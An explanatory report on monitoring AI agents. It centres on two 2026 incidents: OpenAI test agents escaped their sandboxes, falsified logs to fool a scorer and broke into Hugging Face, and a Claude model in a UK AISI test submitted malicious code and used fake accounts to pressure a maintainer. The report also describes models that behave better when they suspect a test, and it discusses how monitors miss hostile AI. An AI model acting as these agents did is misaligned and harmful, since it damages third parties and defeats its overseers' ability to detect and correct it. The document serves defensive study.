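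A company can instead plant harmful sessions among the real ones and count how many the monitor flags. OpenAI's deliberate tests could be used this way, but calculating a detection rate requires the number of attempts as well as the number of alarms. If 500 of the moderate alarms came from tests, the detection rate would be 50% with 1,000 attempts and 5% with 10,000. The rate would also apply only to the kinds of harm the testers thought of.

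Companies can also find misses in old records, if the records still exist. Mandiant reports that intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a stealthy program, lasted 393 days on average, while a standard policy is to delete logs after 90 days. By the time a victim discovered the intrusion, the evidence of how it began was usually gone. A company that keeps its agents' transcripts for several years can run each new monitor over them and count the harmful sessions that the old one missed. That count is a minimum, because the new monitor will miss some too.

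## Two incidents of 2026 and how they were noticed

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and both companies published dated accounts of the intrusion. The accounts show what a company's monitors recorded before an incident, which outsiders rarely learn. OpenAI's staff had noticed signs of trouble three times in the seven weeks before the agents got in.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the test ran in sandboxes meant to have no internet access. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards in its products to measure the models' full ability. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but a research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage. Many agents had tasks that were probably impossible, and they looked for ways to cheat. They reached the internet through an internal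 service that supplied software packages, then broke into Hugging Face to look for clues about how OpenAI scored the test.

### What OpenAI noticed

| Date | Sign | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission | Similar activity continued in June |
| June 27 | A security tool detected a scan of the research network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that stopping the test was not required |
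| July 5 | An alert followed the failure of the package service | Staff took the service offline and closed the routes they had found, and testing resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | A security tool detected unusual requests involving accounts and permissions | Staff began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |

The responders on June 27 worked out that agents were using the package service to send each other messages and to reach other parts of the network. But OpenAI reports that on July 5 and 6, the leaders of incident response did not know about the messages or see why they mattered.

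The July 5 response was much more vigorous. Agents had used the package service so heavily that it stopped working, and staff investigated and found that agents had gained administrator access to it. Staff revoked the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to the service's developer. This closed that route to the internet, but the agents still had a reason to look for another, and just after midnight on July 8 (all times are UTC), agents were back on the internet.

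The intrusion at Hugging Face took place from July 11 to 13, and OpenAI reports no alert from those days. The alert on July 19 concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's report treats those attacks as separate from the events that led to the intrusion. OpenAI therefore discovered the intrusion while investigating a different incident.

### What Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face had found the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, credits a monitor that uses a language model to sort through security telemetry. The monitor found the intrusion by connecting several signals, rather than from any single alarm.

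In this real case, an AI monitor caught AI intruders from telemetry, without their transcripts. We can't tell much from it about how accurate the monitor is, because Hugging Face gives no figures for false alarms or missed intrusions. The intruders were also extremely noisy. Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 actions in the campaign, most of which failed. Even if each action had only a one in 1,000 chance of raising an alarm, the campaign would raise about 18 alarms on average.

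The harder problem was recognising which alarms mattered. *Lessons Learned from the Hugging Face Security Team*, Evron's summary of a briefing by the company's staff, reports that their systems raised alerts, but at the wrong level of severity. An article for SANS, a security training institute, reports that each of the early probes fell below the threshold for escalation. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face as saying that the successful path was "hidden inside the noise" of thousands of failed ones. Combining weak signals was the right approach, but it was harder than usual because the agents worked from many short-lived sandboxes.

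Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, estimates that they were active inside its systems for about two and a half days of the four-and-a-half-day campaign. This is quick by the standards of human intrusions, since the median dwell time in Mandiant's 2025 cases was 14 days, but it was too slow to prevent serious damage. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents were sharing Hugging Face's production credentials with each other 26 minutes after they first extracted its internal data. Later that day they ran their first commands on one of its machines, and in under 13 hours they had administrator access to several groups of machines.

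July 11 was a Saturday, which may have contributed to the delay. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Luck may also have shortened the intrusion. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that many of the agents' runs ended early on July 12, including those of all the main coordinators they identified. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply before the company shut the agents out. An intruder without a time limit might have continued without slowing down.

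After detecting the attack, Hugging Face still did not know who the intruder was or exactly what it had done. Its staff used AI to analyse the attack log in hours instead of the usual days. The first models they tried, hosted by outside providers, refused to help because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Hugging Face could run itself. Some questions were still too hard to settle. SANS reports that the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because leftover code from the test looked the same as real rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence.

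The SANS article recommends planting decoy credentials and machines throughout a network. (Its author helped write the security community's post-mortem and asks readers to discount his enthusiasm for it.) Decoys suit this case well because Hugging Face had plenty of ambiguous alarms. An alarm from a decoy needs little interpretation, though a decoy catches only intruders that touch it.

### How the two companies made the connection

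On July 16, Hugging Face knew that an AI system had attacked it but not which model. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company had yet identified OpenAI's agents as the intruders.

The July 19 alert led OpenAI's staff to an outside account where agents had been storing files. On July 20, the staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and had found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. OpenAI told the public about the incident on July 21.

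That was 24 days after the June 27 alert. At the end of July, Forlini (2026) wrote in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that OpenAI's ability to monitor its agents would be in doubt if it had been fully unaware of what they were doing. OpenAI's later report showed that some of its staff had known of similar behaviour since May, which raises the different question of why they let the tests continue.

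### Why the warnings did not stop it

Missing coverage is part of the answer. OpenAI's monitor for coding agents covered almost all of their traffic, but OpenAI had mostly not extended this kind of monitoring to research work. That work included ExploitGym, for which OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July. A company can therefore report almost complete coverage and still have a large group of agents that its best monitor doesn't cover.

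Monitoring a small, well-chosen share of those agents might have been enough. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. Agents were also more likely to join in the longer they worked. A monitor that read only long runs on unsolved tasks would have covered much of the trouble, but OpenAI found these patterns only afterwards.

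The June 27 alert is the clearest case of an alarm that people did not act on. The security tool flagged the activity, and staff traced it to the right test but let it continue. Network scanning is easy to explain away during a test of hacking ability, just as analysts learn to dismiss alarms with a legitimate cause. But the test was supposed to measure attacks on assigned targets, which did not include OpenAI's internal network.

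Staff misclassified the July 5 event. They treated it as a compromised service and handled it competently as such, but did not treat it as evidence that many agents were cooperating to get around their restrictions, which would have been a reason to keep the test switched off. OpenAI acknowledges that agents' behaviour does not always fit traditional categories of safety or security incident, and that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It is now writing rules that make certain behaviour grounds for escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents. Hugging Face made a similar but milder mistake when its systems rated genuine alarms as minor.

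*The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) argues that the incident was a failure of security operations more than a demonstration of what AI can do. OpenAI gave every agent access to a shared service that was connected to the network, and security engineers have known for decades to expect a sandbox to fail. The alert history largely supports this argument, since a conventional security tool found the problem two weeks before the intrusion. The agents' abilities still mattered, because the agents found a new way out within days of OpenAI closing the old one.

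### Whether the present monitor would have caught it

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of written reasoning to the training and testing of its most advanced models. It says that if the current system had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The agents wrote openly about what they were doing, even when they were planning to deceive the program that scored them. More than 50 of them found the main message board within a few hours of its first message on July 8. If a monitor had only a 10% chance of catching each of 50 agents, and the chances were independent, it would have a 99.5% chance of catching at least one. The breach came more than two days later, so the monitor did not need to be especially fast or accurate.

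But OpenAI made this judgement about a case it already understood. Its staff had spent weeks learning what this behaviour looked like and, according to the report, used hindsight to improve their methods for finding it. Testing a monitor on the incident that shaped it, like testing a malware detector on its training data, gives weak evidence about the next incident, which may look quite different.

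OpenAI also doesn't say how often the monitor would have raised the same alarm over harmless runs. It reports that all current advanced models commonly look for unintended shortcuts, and that developers sometimes want them to find one. A monitor that alerted staff to every attempt to find a shortcut would have caught this one, but staff might have stopped paying attention to the alerts long before July.

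No outsider has confirmed the claim. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their work did not include checking OpenAI's plans for preventing another incident. More importantly, an earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and on June 27 OpenAI had two weeks' warning.

### A deadline for pausing

Under OpenAI's new response rules, the monitor is supposed to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The most severe alerts, such as those for breaking through an important security boundary, page staff at any hour, and staff can end the experiment. If they cannot prove within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a system to stop a test automatically if nobody answers.

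The important change in the new rule is that staff would have to stop a test unless they had a sufficient reason to let it continue. The June 27 test continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it.

On July 19, the alert came at 12:03, and staff began stopping the test at 17:37. At 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the security tool that had raised the alert. A rule like the new one would have required a pause by 13:03, even allowing 30 minutes for the notification and another 30 for the decision.

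An hour would still have been too long once the agents were extracting data from Hugging Face, because they were sharing its credentials within 26 minutes. The rule works best if the monitor raises its alarm earlier, while agents are still looking for a way out.

It also depends on a low false alarm rate, because frequent unnecessary pauses would tempt staff to dismiss alerts too quickly. Training and testing probably produce many more borderline cases than ordinary coding work, and OpenAI has not published alarm rates for them.

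Stopping agents also requires knowing where they are. OpenAI's teams reported on July 23 that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family. On July 29 they found and shut down another version that was still running with little traffic. OpenAI does not suggest that this version was hiding. METR had concluded earlier in the year that a rogue group of agents could not withstand a determined effort to shut it down. Judging by this episode, even a determined effort can take longer than a company expects.

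### Using AI to read 1,300 transcripts

Wijk and Cotra, from METR, and Greenblatt, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. About 1,200 agents had used the main message board, and roughly 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

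Three people could not read all this, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable". The investigators used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript. At that price, reading the imagined fleet's million daily sessions would cost $300 million a day. This exaggerates the cost of routine monitoring, because the investigators ran experiments and asked many different questions about unusually long transcripts. But it gives a sense of how expensive it can be to understand an incident in detail, even when investigators know that something went wrong and roughly when.

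The investigators' tools made mistakes that a monitor could also make. The program that sorted the messages was especially bad at distinguishing attempts to trick the scoring program from attempts to tamper with logs, so the investigators merged the two categories. The investigators themselves thought, until their third visit, that a recurring word in the messages referred to a phase of a project, when it was an agent's name. A monitor that has to reach a verdict in seconds could not return to the evidence to correct such a mistake.

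The records were also imperfect. The investigators had to reconstruct some of the times, and their data was missing a small share of the agents' activity. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents successfully falsified the record of some of their actions, although every instance the investigators found was small. If some tampering went unnoticed, the true share is higher.

OpenAI's report seems to contradict this, stating that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that its scoring programs and monitors ultimately receive. The two accounts may refer to different records or use different definitions of altering a record. Either way, a monitor should compare an agent's transcript with records from outside the agent's sandbox, which are harder for the agent to change.

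The agents' motives make the tampering less alarming than it sounds. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, agents wanted to fool the automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would check how they had solved the task. They showed no interest in fooling people and didn't seem interested in disguising their reasoning, which is why the investigators could learn so much from it. Agents that wanted to deceive people and expected them to read the reasoning might have left a far less useful record.

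OpenAI had some control over what the investigators published. It could redact any information that was not already public, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators also write that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions and say that OpenAI removed nothing important to them, apart from redactions they point out.

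### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The second incident also happened in July 2026 during a test of hacking ability. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, describes it in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the model's behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

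OpenAI's agents had to break out of a sandbox to reach the internet. In the institute's test, the model already had internet access and its safeguards against hacking were off, so there was much less to stop it from carrying out an attack.

Unlike the Hugging Face case, the scenario can be replayed with one detail changed to see whether the behaviour changes. Telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make attacks less common. This weakens the possible excuse that the model took everything in the test to be simulated, although it may not have believed what it was told.

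When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful, so its answers about harm predicted its actions poorly. This is mildly encouraging for monitoring, because a model that carries out an attack may still recognise it as harmful when it has no task to finish. A second copy working as a monitor might therefore flag the attack. The replays did not test this, and a copy that reads a long transcript may judge less clearly than one that answers a direct question.

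Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested. Training may have made them better behaved, or they may have behaved well because they recognised the test. The second explanation alone could produce a large apparent improvement. Suppose a model attacks in 10% of the runs it treats as real and in none of those it treats as tests. If it treats 20% of runs as tests, testers will see attacks in 8% of all runs. If a newer version treats 70% as tests, they will see attacks in only 3%, although the model would be just as dangerous in real use.

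Testers can compare runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it does not, but this helps only if the model reliably writes down its suspicions. Models that recognise tests are also a problem for companies that plant harmful tasks among real ones to measure their monitor's detection rate. If agents recognise the planted tasks and refuse them, the company will have few harmful sessions to test its monitor on, and those few may come from the agents that are worst at recognising tests.

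### What two known cases can establish

The Hugging Face intrusion shows that a leading AI developer can fail to notice and stop a large group of misbehaving agents before they harm anyone else. It also shows that another company can sometimes detect such agents before their developer does, even without access to their transcripts.

Two cases cannot provide a detection rate, because nobody knows how many similar incidents went unnoticed. The known cases are also likely to have been unusually easy to notice. OpenAI's July 5 alert came after agents had overloaded a service, and Hugging Face's monitor had thousands of failed actions as evidence. A few agents doing the same things slowly would have produced neither signal. Since OpenAI's agents were trying to deceive a scoring program, their case provides almost no evidence about how well a monitor would detect agents trying to hide from it.

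We also can't tell from these incidents how often ordinary agents misbehave, because both took place in hacking tests with safeguards removed. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside their task when they worked under the instructions and software that its customers use. A company with 10,000 machines should therefore expect a much lower rate of misbehavior than these tests suggest.

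## Analyses of searching the whole internet for hostile AI

OpenAI and Hugging Face could each shut down their own computers once they understood what was happening. If a hostile AI copied itself onto other people's computers around the world, nobody could shut down all of them. Several writers have therefore asked whether an automatic system could search the whole internet for such an AI and remove it. Nobody has built this kind of system, so the evidence consists of arguments, a crisis exercise and comparisons with ordinary security software.

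*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022) sketched an "AI immune system" for the world. The internet would become much more secure, and a network of devices would use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that appeared to be running hostile AI agents. Critch mainly argued that many states and companies should share such a project instead of leaving it to one laboratory, and conceded that the system needed a lot more detail. In reply, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of AI, asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused.

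### Sending one AI to remove another

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers a more targeted approach. Vermeer works at RAND, an American research organisation, and his paper examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice against an AI that was spreading around the world. One option is a "hunter/killer AI", which would enter computers, find the hostile AI and remove it. It would need:

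- hacking abilities good enough to enter new computers and keep running on them
- the ability to defeat an opponent that adapts and has a lot of computing power
- reliable human control, or goals that match people's own

Vermeer assumes that developers could supply the hacking abilities, because the hostile AI would presumably have them already. He doubts that a hunter could be both strong enough to win and safe enough to control. A tightly restricted hunter may lose to an unrestricted opponent, while one with as much independence as its target could become a second uncontrolled AI. Other AI models could supervise the hunter, but Vermeer notes that this might weaken it too. Supervision might fail anyway, since Engels and colleagues estimated that overseers would usually lose to much stronger models in three of their four games.

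The hunter would have a big advantage in computing power, because it could use whole data centres while the hostile AI would have to gather its computing power from machines it had broken into. Vermeer thinks this might make up for the restrictions, if an AI's abilities depend on how much computing power it has. He rates AI tools as more likely to work than the other two options he examines, damaging electronics with nuclear explosions in space and shutting down the internet. But he calls the tools highly speculative and concludes that preventing such a crisis is much better than relying on any of them.

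The paper assumes that the authorities already know about the hostile AI and have judged it an imminent threat, so much of the monitoring problem is solved before the hunter starts work. Vermeer also gives no detection or false alarm rates, and even a very accurate hunter could do a lot of damage. If it searched a billion computers and wrongly removed software from one in 10,000, it would damage 100,000 of them, possibly including some in hospitals and power stations.

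A hunter that enters computers without permission, spreads and resists removal would also look much like the AI it was hunting. Companies' monitors would probably flag it, and another country's hunter might attack it. Most of this risk comes from breaking in. If owners installed the hunter themselves, it would need no hacking abilities and would be closer to ordinary security software, but it would cover only computers whose owners agreed to install it.

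### A four-way dilemma

In the discussion below Critch's post, one commenter argued that any automatic off switch for hostile AI would run into one of four problems.

| Type of monitor | Problem |
|---|---|
| Imprecise and quick to act | It shuts down every computer |
| Imprecise and reluctant to act | A hostile AI can probably go unnoticed |
| Precise and never updated | Its developers must get it right permanently, without testing it on newer AI |
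| Precise and regularly updated | Attackers can target the updates and the people who write them |

A monitor that is quick to act could do serious damage without shutting down every computer. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, yet the outage grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks. If the monitor checked a billion computers once a day with a 1% false alarm rate, it would shut down about 10 million harmless ones every day, more than the CrowdStrike update crashed. Even at 0.4%, the false alarm rate that Anthropic reported for Claude Code's two-stage check, it would shut down about 4 million a day.

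Another commenter, an engineer, suggested having people review each alarm before the system acted. At ten minutes per alarm, 10 million alarms a day would keep about 208,000 people busy full time. The system could instead respond mildly, for example by slowing a suspicious computer's connection, but that would give a real hostile AI more time.

A reluctant monitor might provide a useful warning of a hostile AI, but it could not be relied on to remove the AI. Suppose the AI is on 1,000 computers, and the monitor has only a 1% chance of flagging each copy. If the chances are independent, which is an optimistic assumption for identical copies, the monitor will almost certainly flag at least one. Investigators can then study that copy and look for others like it. Removal is much harder because it requires finding every copy, and even a 99% chance of finding each one would leave about ten running.

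Evidence from malware detectors suggests that a monitor that never changes would not stay accurate. Several detectors became much less accurate within a year or two, and AI agents are probably changing faster than malware. The engineer pointed out that some fixed systems are very hard to hack because they keep their program in memory that nobody can rewrite remotely and run no other code. A device like this could still enforce a narrow rule, such as disconnecting a data centre when it receives a valid command, but it could not recognise a hostile AI. It would therefore make sense to use fixed devices for the shutdown and leave detection to software that developers can update.

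Updates are a weakness, as the CrowdStrike outage shows. Security software has such deep access to a computer that a small fault can stop the whole machine. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, but millions of machines had already installed it, and staff had to repair many of them by hand.

But this was an accident, and a malicious update could be much harder to notice. It might make the monitor ignore one particular AI but otherwise run normally. In 2020, investigators discovered that spies had hidden malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds, and up to 18,000 customers had installed it.

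Developers can limit the damage by sending each update to a few machines first. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the machines that crashed and stopped there, it would have crashed 85,000 instead of 8.5 million. Gradual releases catch crashes well because crashes are obvious, but a blind spot in the monitor could pass through every stage unnoticed. They also leave most machines on the old monitor for longer, which is a problem if the hostile AI has already learned to evade it.

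As another protection, the engineer proposed that the computers examining internet traffic send a central computer only short alerts in a fixed format and a regular signal that they are still working. An attacker who took over one of them could invent or suppress alerts, but would have difficulty reaching the central computer. The engineer added that a monitor can miss a hostile AI without being hacked, so its ordinary error rate may matter more than its security.

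Precision is a matter of degree, which is a better objection to the dilemma than any technical fix. A real monitor would probably have all four problems to some extent. The dilemma is a good reason not to connect a worldwide monitor directly to an off switch, but it doesn't prove that such a monitor is impossible.

### The defender's advantages

People defending their own computers have legal access to the hardware, so they can unplug a machine, and a hostile AI usually can't stop them. They can also examine the machine's disk on another computer, or erase it and start again from a clean copy, as Hugging Face did with about a third of its infrastructure.

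Defenders may also have better models. An AI that spreads across the internet might well run on an open-weight model, since anyone can copy one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an October 2026 estimate that these models trail closed ones by six to seven months on hacking and other cyber tasks. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two leading open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months, so the gap may be shrinking.

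This lead helps only if the hostile AI runs on an open-weight model and defenders can use a better one. At Hugging Face, though, the attackers included an unreleased model, and the defenders used an open-weight one.

Defenders also need time to act on what a better model finds. Epoch AI reports that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users, so users were still exposed to the flaws.

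Another advantage is that a hostile AI has to keep avoiding mistakes. Suppose each copy has a one in 10,000 chance per day of giving itself away. If the chances are independent, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 1,000 copies will give itself away within a month, but only a 3% chance with ten copies. Large groups are therefore much harder to hide than small ones. However, somebody still has to recognise what the mistake means, and OpenAI's staff did not do so in June.

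In *To defend against malicious AI*, Nouri (2025) argues that society should make more use of these advantages by building a "digital immune system". Nouri proposes "defensive AI", which would learn what normal activity looks like, flag departures from it, and act before people knew anything was wrong. One model might watch equipment in an electricity substation, and another might check orders for synthetic DNA. Nouri points out that banks already flag fraudulent card payments within milliseconds and that email providers catch phishing in a similar way.

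Banks have an easier problem in several ways. They own the payment records, and a wrongly blocked payment is easy to correct. Customers soon complain when a payment is wrongly blocked or wrongly allowed, so banks have plenty of labelled examples, whereas nobody has any of a hostile AI spreading around the world. Nouri's version is still more practical than Critch's because each monitor would protect one system whose owner had agreed to it. A false alarm at a substation might be expensive, but it would not shut down computers in other countries.

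### When the hostile AI can support itself

Some of these advantages would shrink against what security researchers call highly autonomous cyber-capable agents, AI systems that could attack well-defended networks for weeks or months without human help. The more worrying ones could also get their own money and computing power, coordinate many copies of themselves, and change their methods when defenders found them.

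If an AI like this could pay for computing power, it would not need to break into every computer it used, and the provider's monitoring would show only another paying customer. Legal access to the hardware would help only if the provider had a reason to inspect it. Studying a captured copy would also help less, because the remaining copies could change before defenders finished searching for them.

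The hostile AI could also choose poorly defended targets. Small utilities and healthcare providers often struggle to follow even today's security advice, so the best defensive models may not reach them for years. A lead of six or seven months does little to protect organisations that take longer than that to install an update.

Such an AI may not appear soon, because it would have to pay for its computers, keep its copies working together and stick to its goals, all while people tried to shut it down. Failing at any of these might stop it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could coordinate, but they depended on OpenAI's computers.

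According to a simple extrapolation made in early 2026, highly autonomous agents might become feasible between 2028 and 2030. The extrapolation assumed that the length of the tasks AI can complete would keep doubling every seven or eight months, and that test tasks were a good guide to real attacks. The July incident makes the earlier end of that range more plausible, but it doesn't show how soon an AI could support itself.

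The case against the defender is strongest when the defender relies on detection alone. Researchers have proposed many other measures, including better protection for the weights of powerful models, help for organisations with weak security, and identity checks on people who buy computing power. Each gives defenders another chance if a monitor fails, but most measures designed specifically for autonomous agents are still untested.

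### Watching data centres instead of every computer

A much smaller search could focus on large data centres. Developers train the most capable models on thousands of specialised chips that work together for weeks or months. Such a site uses a lot of electricity, and its chips come from a few suppliers. Inspectors can contact its owner, who already has records of who uses the machines.

Suppose a monitor checks each of 1,000 such data centres and a billion other computers once a day, with a 1% false alarm rate. The data centres would produce about ten false alarms a day, which a team could investigate, while the other computers would produce 10 million.

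This comparison makes data centres look easier to monitor than they are, because judging a whole site is much harder than judging a laptop. One site may run work for thousands of customers, and a hostile AI might use only a tiny part of it. Electricity and chip use can reveal that somebody is training a large model, but not what the model will do. To find that out, the monitor would need access to the work itself, which customers may not want to give.

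Even owners can lose track of what is running, as OpenAI did when it overlooked one version of its research model during the July shutdown. An outside inspector would probably know less about a site than its owner.

Monitoring data centres also misses AI that runs elsewhere. Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched the performance of the most advanced models within a year. A dangerous ability that first appeared in a monitored data centre might therefore be available on home computers about a year later. Stealing a model's weights could shorten this delay, although the thief would still need enough hardware to run the model.

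The monitoring could remain useful after that, because thousands of copies still need a lot of computing power. It would limit how large a hostile AI could grow within the monitored sites, but it could miss one that rented small amounts of computing power from many providers.

Some countries might refuse to take part. Limiting who can buy chips gives the seller some influence, but less than it might seem. Nouri says the Chinese company Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting hundreds of them, including its own designs. A country that can build its own large data centres has less reason to let foreigners inspect them in exchange for chips.

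### Privacy and borders

A monitor on every computer would collect information mostly about people who had done nothing wrong. At the rate Los Alamos recorded, a billion computers would produce 1.6 trillion records a day. These would show when people logged in and which programs they ran, but might not reveal what an AI was trying to do. Reading files and messages would give the monitor better evidence but would be far more intrusive.

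A monitor could run on each computer, analyse the data there and send out only its alarms. This would protect privacy better, but the searchers would have to trust a monitor on a machine they did not control, where the computer's owner or a hostile AI might have altered it. Nouri argues that defensive AI needs privacy protection from the start and strong defences against tampering, because it would handle sensitive data inside critical systems. A worldwide monitor would be an extremely attractive target for the same reason, and whoever took it over might gain access to a billion computers.

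Searching another country's computers without permission is dangerous as well as difficult. If an American hunter entered computers in China, the Chinese government could not easily tell whether it was removing a hostile AI or spying. The confusion would be worse if states were already threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes deterrence based on such threats, which it calls "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". A state that expected sabotage might well treat a search of its data centres as the start of it.

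Agreements made in advance would reduce this risk. Vermeer's paper covers only actions that the United States could take alone, because there might be no time to negotiate during a crisis. He concludes that planning with other countries beforehand would create more options, such as fast local and national responses that do less damage than one worldwide action. Each country could then search its own computers under its own laws, though the AI could survive wherever nobody searched.

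### Working out who is responsible

Even if a monitor finds an attack, governments may not know whether a person, a state or an AI is behind it. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) studied how officials might respond to this uncertainty. RAND ran the same two-hour exercise four times in 2025, with participants playing senior advisers to the US president. In the first half, they learned of a huge cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, with no clear culprit. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried it out and were spreading around the world.

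The participants' preferred responses depended heavily on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and prepare for Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| An uncontrolled AI | Work quickly with China to lock down networks |

The United States could not easily mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time. Blaming the wrong party could therefore do more harm than taking longer to identify the right one, and a hostile AI might benefit if two governments blamed each other.

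The participants also doubted that the government could act on the right answer. It would depend on the owners of affected networks for information about the AI's behaviour, and it had little ability to shut down particular robots, vehicles or industrial systems. Some participants suggested building physical off switches into such products, but two of the groups raised concerns about security and civil rights. Anyone who gained control of an off switch could use it to shut down the product.

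The exercise is better evidence of what officials would want to know than of what would happen. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The organisers also supplied the correct answer after a week, so the exercise did not test whether investigators could find it themselves.

In the Hugging Face case, the two companies identified the attacker about a week after the intrusion ended, but this depended on OpenAI examining its own agents' files and getting in touch. A hostile state would be unlikely to do the same, and an AI running without an operator might have no developer who could recognise it.

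Participants therefore looked for actions that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that attackers might have compromised. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* also argues for protecting likely targets, because a defence that could stop a superintelligent AI would work whether the AI was acting alone or for a state, a company or a criminal. It says another RAND paper is optimistic that the United States can design practical safeguards of this kind. Nobody has tested such safeguards against a superintelligent AI, but defenders can start strengthening hospitals and power stations before they find a hostile AI or agree on who sent it.
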